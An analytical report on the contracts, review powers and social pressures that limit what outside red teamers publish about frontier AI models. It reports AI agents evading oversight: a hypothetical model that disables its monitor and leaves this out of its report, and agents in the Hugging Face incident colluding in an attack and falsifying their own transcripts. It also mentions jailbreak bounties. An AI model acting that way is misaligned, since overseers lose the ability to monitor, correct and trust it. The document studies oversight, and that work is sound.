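The supplier terms separately protect the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and anything the tester creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. A result can therefore lose this protection when OpenAI launches the model. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots" of a model, so outputs from a checkpoint that differs from the launched version stay confidential.

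The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester may need OpenAI's permission to tell readers which restrictions it accepted.

A supplier may still use its work for research, teaching or academic publication if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI reviews and approves the text in writing before publication. Even a paper that contains no confidential information therefore needs approval. The ban on commercial use is awkward for a testing firm because a published report also advertises the firm's services, and the excerpts do not define the boundary between research and marketing.

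The researcher terms are looser. A researcher can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the public version of OpenAI's technology. Confidentiality also ends two years after information is disclosed, except that the researcher must protect a trade secret for as long as it remains one. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes care to hide. An unpublished training method would probably qualify. Whether a dangerous answer from a model would qualify is less clear, and the excerpt does not name anyone to settle a disagreement about it.

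A two-year limit would have kept the first GPT-4o testers from discussing their checkpoints freely until March 2026, after OpenAI had replaced the model.

OpenAI says that it reviews publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy", but the excerpts do not limit its review to those grounds. They also include no standard for refusing approval, no deadline for a reply and no way to appeal. Under the excerpted terms, OpenAI could reject a report because it was embarrassing, or never reply. The tester would probably have to keep a refusal secret too, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how often this happens.

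### One finding, three outcomes

Suppose OpenAI gives a tester a checkpoint in March 2027, two months before the planned launch. While doing maintenance on a company's servers, the model turns off the program that monitors it and leaves this out of its report to the user. The tester was hired to report such failures to OpenAI, and does so. Whether the tester may tell anyone else depends on what OpenAI then does with the model.

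If OpenAI never releases the checkpoint, the finding stays confidential under both sets of terms, even though OpenAI might be using the model internally. A supplier needs OpenAI's written permission to reveal how the model behaved and OpenAI's written approval of the text, and the printed supplier terms set no end date for these duties. A researcher needs written approval until March 2029, and after that only if the information is a trade secret.

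If OpenAI fixes the failure and launches the model in May, the public version and the tested checkpoint are different snapshots. The tester can attack the public version and find that it leaves the monitor alone. A researcher can publish this result at once, while a supplier has to wait for approval. Neither can reveal without OpenAI's consent that an earlier version failed, so readers would not learn that the fault had existed or how close to launch the tester found it. OpenAI can disclose all of this in its system card if it wants to, as it did with GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice.

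If the failure survives in the public version, the researcher can repeat the test on launch day and immediately publish the new results for non-commercial purposes. The paper should leave out the March transcripts unless OpenAI approves them. It should also leave out the fact that OpenAI had known about the failure for two months, although the public may want to know this most.

A supplier still needs written approval in this last case, because all its work product is confidential and OpenAI must approve every publication. The supplier might argue that a test repeated after the contract ended is not work product, but that would be legally risky. The supplier could therefore stay silent about a flaw that any customer can find and, as far as OpenAI's terms of service allow, describe.

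METR's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol seems closer to the researcher terms. METR wrote that it could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on information now public. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. That right covers a good deal, because METR's judgement drew on test scores and descriptions of internal incidents that OpenAI had shared, as well as on METR's own tests.

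### Experts, bounty hunters and other contracts

Experts whom a developer recruits individually may have to keep quiet for even longer. When OpenAI (2023) invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, it told candidates that membership would not restrict them from publishing their research. But it warned that red-teaming projects often involved NDAs or could "remain confidential for an indefinite period". It also said it had published many red-teaming findings itself, in system cards and blog posts. The public could therefore learn of the experts' discoveries, but OpenAI would decide when to publish them and how to describe them. OpenAI may have changed these terms since 2023.

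Early-access programmes let researchers use an unreleased model for projects they design themselves. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a call for applications that closed in January 2025, encouraged researchers to build controlled demonstrations of how reasoning models could cause significant harm. It did not set out any terms for publishing these demonstrations, so applicants could not tell from the call whether a successful one would be made public.

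The strictest terms are in private bug bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) placed all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA, although GPT-5 was already public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used the same wording and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, here meaning one prompt that would get the model to answer five questions about biological dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA.

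Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information, and free use of a copy of the latest public model and its safeguards. Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need express permission to reveal almost anything else, including information about the model they tested, how its safeguards work and any jailbreak they found, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, without further obligation to them.

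Unlike finders under coordinated disclosure, Anthropic's participants have no agreed date after which they may publish, and a fix does not release them from their NDA. The reason to hide a working prompt that unlocks help with a biological weapon is obvious. But the NDA also stops a participant from reporting that the safeguards failed after three hours' work. That report would help the public judge the safeguards without helping an attacker much.

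Secrecy is easier to understand when participants see something the developer has not yet released. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered early access to updated safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The NDA in the later programmes, however, covers work on models that customers can already use.

In March, OpenAI also launched a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The bounty does not cover jailbreaks, and OpenAI directs people who look for them to its occasional private campaigns. A red teamer who wants OpenAI to pay for a biological jailbreak therefore has to accept an NDA, while one who works alone gets no reward but agrees only to the terms of service.

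Outsiders know less about what other developers ask of professional evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Reuters also saw a contract that lets a developer bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but did not say whose contract it was. The rule resembles OpenAI's, and the effect of both depends on how broadly each contract defines "confidential".

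The industry has not agreed on more generous terms. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says outside assessors should maintain confidentiality agreements. It gives them no right to publish, and it says that rules for sharing findings while protecting commercial secrets still need work.

### Comment, accuracy review, redaction and veto

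Developers tend to call every check on a tester's report a "review". The word covers four powers.

| Power | What the developer can do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Read a draft and suggest changes | The tester |
| Accuracy review | Point out factual errors and ask for corrections | The tester or the developer, depending on the contract |
| Redaction | Remove particular information, such as trade secrets | The developer on that information, the tester on the rest |
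| Veto | Stop the report from appearing | The developer |

Testers keep full control over what they publish only if the developer's role is limited to commenting. A right to review for accuracy can also give the developer influence over the conclusions, because these are hard to separate from the facts. In the invented example, the model turned off its monitor in 6 of 100 trials. Writing that it "often evades monitoring" is partly a judgement, and a developer with the final say on accuracy could insist on changing "often" to "rarely".

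OpenAI's 2025 excerpts combine a limited purpose with an unlimited power. The company says that it checks for secrets and errors, but the requirement for written approval amounts to a veto. METR's experience suggests that OpenAI has used this power mainly to redact. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety, and METR says that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. After an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had gone:

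- details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI

He too said that the cuts had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone.

This is good evidence of how OpenAI treated one prominent evaluator whose findings were fairly reassuring, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a small contractor with a damaging report. The informal understanding would matter most if OpenAI badly wanted to suppress a finding, which is also when a company is most likely to rely on its legal rights. METR itself warns that, given these rights, the public should not interpret the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had made the same point in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which it said was all under NDA and should not be called an audit.

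Redaction can make a conclusion harder to check even when it leaves the conclusion intact. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the assumptions behind its finding of low risk and summarised what OpenAI had told it about each one. For the assumption about how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR disclosed only that OpenAI had "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". Readers had to trust METR's opinion of evidence they could not see, and METR had not independently verified OpenAI's statements.

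A developer can give up its right to veto a report but still control which of its non-public information appears in it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

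METR also published a statement that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This tells readers more than an unexplained gap would, though METR acknowledges that deciding what was important was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

The pilot agreements gave companies something close to a veto. A company could leave at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have kept its non-public information out of the public report without outsiders knowing it had taken part.

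Reviewers given confidential access can still publish harsh criticism. Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and it shared non-public material with METR for a review of that report. In the review, published in May 2026, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (METR, 2026).

Developers have also begun to describe narrower powers than those in OpenAI's excerpts. OpenAI told Reuters in October 2026 that it was not seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to conclude and publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. A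 contract can also limit the reasons for a redaction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms between OpenAI and Apollo that do not let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

### What a contract cannot forbid

No NDA can override a court order, and the researcher terms that OpenAI published allow disclosures "required by law or court order". The tester must still try to limit the disclosure, ask for confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would cover a tester who receives a subpoena, but not a voluntary warning to a regulator. A tester who wants to give such a warning needs a whistleblower law that overrides the contract.

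California passed such a law for AI developers in 2025 as part of SB 53, a statute on the most advanced models. It has been in force since January 2026. The text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars these developers from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. This applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's rules, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

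According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and recover their lawyers' fees.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An in-house red teamer who tests for biological or cyber dangers would probably qualify, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers the boundary ambiguous. Other employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, but not when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The state's general whistleblower statute still applies to them, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

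Outside testers are not in either group. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* lists contractors, consultants and external auditors among the people the definition leaves out. METR's staff are employees of METR, not of the developer. The law leaves these groups out even though an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as all employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, made or accepted amendments that narrowed the definition during negotiations with industry in the final weeks. Other whistleblower laws, in the United States and elsewhere, use their own definitions and may protect some of these testers.

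The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high. It must be foreseeable that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Much of what red teamers find, such as sexual images, biased answers or an imitated voice, falls far below that threshold.

Suppose the model that turned off its monitor could plausibly cause harm on that scale. A member of OpenAI's safety staff could report the danger to the Attorney General, and OpenAI could not lawfully use an NDA to prevent this. The outside tester who discovered the failure would not have the same protection under SB 53. The tester could tell that staff member about the danger without breaching the NDA, and the staff member could then decide whether to report it. Even if they did, the public might not find out,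 because the law protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but does not protect an employee who gives the same transcripts to a newspaper.

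## What besides contracts keeps red teamers from speaking freely?

A red teamer who is legally free to publish a finding may still tone it down or leave it out. The developer decides who tests its next model and how much time and information they get. Many testers also have friends at the developer or may want a job there. These pressures affect conscientious testers too, and a fairer contract would not remove them.

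### Dependence on the next invitation

Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, so it can make evaluators cautious without threatening them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

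This dependence can sway people with good motives. An evaluator who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to want to test more dangerous models when they arrive, and may decide that one blunt paragraph isn't worth losing that chance. That decision may be right each time, but an evaluator who always makes it will never report bluntly.

Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcast host, gave the best-known account of losing access. He tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 and found that it would help with almost anything, including harmful requests. OpenAI's staff told him little about the safeguards they were planning. Labenz discussed his worries with people outside the programme and took them to a member of OpenAI's board. By his account, OpenAI then removed him from the programme for talking to outsiders about the model. He didn't tell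 the story publicly until November 2023.

Labenz's account shows how easily a developer can end a tester's access, with no lawsuit and no public explanation. It does not prove that OpenAI punished him for his criticism, because the account is his own and a developer could reasonably object to a tester discussing a secret model with outsiders.

Criticism does not always have this result. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR's critical review of its risk report in May 2026. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. But METR has more protection than a freelance chemist or a small testing firm, because it is well known and hard to replace, and dropping it would have attracted attention.

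### Short testing windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

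Outside evaluators have described short deadlines since then. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to NPR, it narrowed its assessment and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test before release and that he expects this to get worse.

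The six months for GPT-4 and the four days for Astra are not directly comparable, because the six months cover a whole testing period and the four days cover one evaluator's part in the testing. Evaluators have had more time for some work not tied to a launch. METR staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. Later, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Time is shortest just before a release, when each day of delay puts the developer at a disadvantage to its competitors.

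A short deadline affects what testers feel able to say. If an alarming result comes on the last afternoon, they cannot repeat the test, and careful testers hesitate to publish a result that may be a fluke. Testers who find nothing can truthfully write that there was "no evidence" of a danger, even if they found none mainly because they had little time to look.

### Missing information

An outsider who finds a fault often does not know how often it occurs or whether the developer has already fixed it, so most will hedge. If they raise the alarm and the developer then reveals a fact they didn't have, they look careless and may find it harder to be taken seriously next time.

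Labenz was in this position. He has since credited OpenAI with preparing more precautions before GPT-4's release than he had known about. He may have been more alarmed than the facts warranted, but his alarm was reasonable given what OpenAI had told him.

Testers can fill some of these gaps by asking the developer's staff, but they then depend on the staff's goodwill. An employee is likely to explain more than the agreement requires to an outsider they have found fair and discreet.

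### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

In such a small field, many people know each other. METR disclosed in one report that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and that some people directly involved in the project had "close personal relationships with AI company staff". NPR reports that METR has since set up a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

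People also move between evaluators and AI developers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models while Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean an evaluator may be writing about a future employer.

Red teamers can soften a report out of friendship, even when they aren't thinking about their job prospects. The employee who suffers most from a harsh report may be the one who persuaded the company to let them in. Few people want to publicly embarrass someone who did them that favour, and doing so might weaken the company's most useful advocate for outside scrutiny.

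In-house testers risk losing their jobs if they speak freely. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his reply that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary on the case, he also said the company told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of a memo he had written about security.

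Others have left by choice. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 and wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues when he left that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected such complaints in an internal memo. Neither man was a red teamer, but in-house red teamers answer to the same management.

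### How METR and Redwood wrote the Hugging Face report

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how they did it in enough detail to show several of these pressures.

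The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The day before, METR had published a list of questions that a thorough investigation of such an incident should answer. Three of its topics were missing from the agreement:

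- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators were not to judge the company's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes.

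The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, but the work took six days over three visits, mainly because the investigators kept finding gaps in the material. Most of the material was transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, later about 285 | Too little to support confident conclusions |
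| 5–6 August | About 285 | Evidence that the set covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, and a major new finding |

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts. The investigators asked for broader data during the first visit and received the complete record of the agents' message board late on the final day. On 3 August they proposed a wider search for transcripts, but were willing to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because the search would take too long.

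During the second visit, they tested how complete the set was. They took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. In their next draft, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale, found that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back to see a fuller one.

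The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found such falsification in about 7% of the set. A report based on the planned two days would have missed this. Stating the gaps openly in each draft probably helped the investigators get the missing data, since OpenAI otherwise faced a published report with a prominent warning about the gaps.

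Even six days were too few for the investigators to do all the reading themselves, so they gave much of it to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. They ran twelve searches across the full set for particular kinds of behaviour, but lacked the time to read or use much of the analysis from three of them. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later comment that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

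### Redactions and edits

OpenAI had agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also had to remove some figures and details of their methods.

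OpenAI sent comments on each of the main drafts. Wijk and colleagues say they corrected errors in response and edited the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". The last round of redactions and edits arrived on 24 August, two days before publication. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs, and the investigators did not see it before it was public.

They say on the first page of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". In a footnote, they say they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims.

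The two statements are compatible, because the first concerns what OpenAI removed and the second concerns the authors' own choices, such as which finding to put first or how strong an adjective to use. A reader who accepts every fact in the report still doesn't know how it would have read if the authors had not needed to be invited back. Few evaluators admit to this kind of influence, and METR and Redwood deserve credit for doing so.

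One reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted outsiders to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating a plane crash.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

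The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. In September its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal chats with the researcher to delete automatically. The Free Press Journal names the researcher as Greenblatt and reports that the inquiry began after a press article about Astra's design, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak.

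OpenAI says it dismissed the three because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company's research leaders said they had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken policy more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

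The three former employees dispute this:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
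- Balesni says that the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its secrets. He denies leaking anything.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says that she once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three employees after an internal investigation, and that the investigation concerned, at least in part, their contact with outsiders. They disagree about whether anyone passed on secrets and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the employees mishandled, so outsiders cannot settle either point. Its denial is also narrow, because a company can tolerate employees who criticise it yet treat close contact with an evaluator as a breach of trust.

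Korbak's earlier public remarks fit either account. Before the dismissals, he wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The remarks suggest that OpenAI accepted open criticism for a time, but they do not explain why the company changed its mind about him.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. Still, employees who do not know which conversations with outsiders could get them fired will probably have fewer, and evaluators rely on these conversations to understand what they see. In a letter to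 OpenAI, the three asked the company to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but so far it has not. On 22 October METR published the results of its three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors, although the new terms let OpenAI choose which employees some of the assessors may interview. METR, which had a relationship with OpenAI to protect, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, though it may have had nothing useful to add.

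### What evaluators gain by staying close

Keeping a distance from developers would remove some of these pressures, but evaluators would lose a lot of help that depends on good relations. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI helped the team in ways their agreement did not require. It raised the limits on how fast the team could use its models to analyse the data, and switched off safeguards that had been blocking the team's questions about hacking. Nine OpenAI researchers explained the incident in some depth, and one helped check nearly 19 million records that the team did not have.

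During three-week stays at Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's testers also found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and a number of others in OpenAI's. An outsider could not have lawfully attacked these internal systems, and probably could not have described them well enough to propose a fix.

Closeness can also speed up repairs. An engineer who trusts a tester may start fixing a fault after a phone call, while a formal report can wait for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* makes a similar case for placing a company's own risk staff among the engineers, since warnings sent to a central team can end up "filed rather than acted on". The argument is plausible for outside testers too, but it concerns how well warnings reach the developer, and the public may still not learn of them.

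### Telling tact from self-censorship

An evaluator can reword a finding tactfully without changing how readers understand the danger. Self-censorship leaves readers less informed or less worried than the evidence justifies. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because both can produce a calm and polite report.

Comparing drafts would give the most direct evidence. The Hugging Face report is a good case because the team received its last set of transcripts before it submitted the draft of 19 August. Later changes must therefore have come mainly from OpenAI's feedback, its redactions and the team's second thoughts. A reviewer whom both sides trusted could sort these changes into corrections, protection of secrets and changes of emphasis. The reviewer could also give the August draft to one group of experts and the published report to another, then ask both how serious the incident was.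 Similar answers would suggest that the edits had only made the report more tactful. If readers of the published report were clearly less worried, and corrections of fact did not explain the difference, the editing had played down the incident.

Evaluators' statements elsewhere are weaker evidence, but they are already available. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot that might be the last. The report is much drier. Since the investigator could publish the stronger view in the same week, the difference looks more like tact, or the ordinary restraint of a technical report, than suppression. The report also includes findings plainly embarrassing for OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts. Neither point shows what the investigators might have left out of both texts.

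If developers published who tested each model and whom they did not invite back, researchers could check whether harsh critics lose access more often than others. This would help show whether evaluators have good reason to be afraid, though researchers would have to allow for innocent explanations, such as a model that needs different expertise. Researchers could also use a confidential survey to ask red teamers what they left out of their reports and why. This would reach people like Labenz, whose experience appears in no published evaluation.

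## How much of what red teamers find becomes public?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of red teamers' findings becomes public, because developers do not publish a count of all reports, including those that never left the company. Nondisclosure agreements make the share even harder to estimate, because they can stop testers from revealing that a test took place.

The available evidence, though skewed, consistently suggests that the public usually gets a developer's summary of a finding rather than the finding itself. This evidence comes from researchers who compare public documents, developers who answer questionnaires, and journalists who learn of withheld results. Public documents are most informative about the companies that like to publish, questionnaires record only what a company is willing to admit, and the cases that reach the press are probably more embarrassing than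 average.

### Six exercises from the early years

For their 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues searched for reports and news stories about red-teaming and found six exercises they could study: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4, DeepMind's test of Gopher (an early language model), Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. The researchers asked who did the testing, what resources they had and how much the organisers shared afterwards.

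In three of the six cases, the organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had released a full set of attacks on its early models, while OpenAI and DeepMind had released only examples. The organisers of the other three exercises had published none. Anthropic considered the results of its national security tests on Claude 2 too sensitive to publish. It was testing a way to share them with the people who needed to know, but Feffer and colleagues assumed it had not yet shared them.

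The organisers usually disclosed what crowdworkers cost, but not what experts cost. They also often gave few details of how they had fixed a problem, so readers could not tell whether it was gone. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

The true proportion of red-teaming exercises that led to published examples at the time was probably lower than three out of six, because the researchers could only find exercises that somebody had already written about. The sample is also tiny, and the models are long obsolete.

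Feffer and colleagues also listed questions for organisers to answer in future, such as who will see the reports and when, and what justifies withholding or delaying any details. They wanted organisers to name the significant risks that testers had knowingly left unexamined. Otherwise, if a report doesn't mention fraud, for example, readers cannot tell whether the testers looked for it.

### Scores for openness in 2025 and 2026

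Two regular indices now compare developers' disclosures. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

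The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies. But most companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The score also covers topics other than red-teaming, such as training data and energy use, so a company could score badly overall and still be fairly open about its tests.

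Wan and colleagues found that companies report many evaluations of capabilities and risks but explain little about their methods, so outsiders often lack the detail to repeat a test. Only some of the companies let third-party evaluators examine a model before release.

The other index deals more directly with safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. These grades cover the quality of the developers' own tests as well as outside testing, and the experts could decide how much weight to give each part.

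One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index is whether a developer has hired independent experts to check the quality and interpretation of its internal tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether the experts' findings were published without redactions. The institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. METR's critical review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 was a similar check, but the institute may not have counted it because it assessed each company on the documents for a single model.

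### What developers say about publication

The same index includes a questionnaire about which outside organisations tested each company's model before release and how their findings could become public. Five of the nine companies returned it. The table combines their answers with what the institute found in public documents.

| Developer and model | Named outside testers | How findings could appear |
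|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Evaluator's report after company review and possible redaction; company summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, the UK and US government institutes, and others | Evaluator's report, with or without company approval; agreed excerpts; company summary; not at all |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Company summary |
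| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Not specified |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI selected every named arrangement except a commitment, made in advance, to reproduce an independent report in full, but its explanations are more restrictive than those selections suggest. The company must still approve the publication of results from before a model's release. It also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, although it shows evaluators its summaries beforehand so they can check the facts.

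Google DeepMind selected only its own summaries. According to an earlier edition of the index (Future of Life Institute, 2025), for the Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries, outside testers chose their own methods and sent Google their analyses and raw data. Google's staff then reviewed the model's outputs, decided how severe each harm was and wrote the reports internally, so the testers had no control over how Google described the results.

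Google did not name those testers individually. It named three testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a small improvement, because a journalist or regulator can ask a named organisation whether it agrees with the company's summary. In the 2025 edition, xAI said that outsiders had tested Grok 4 but did not name them.

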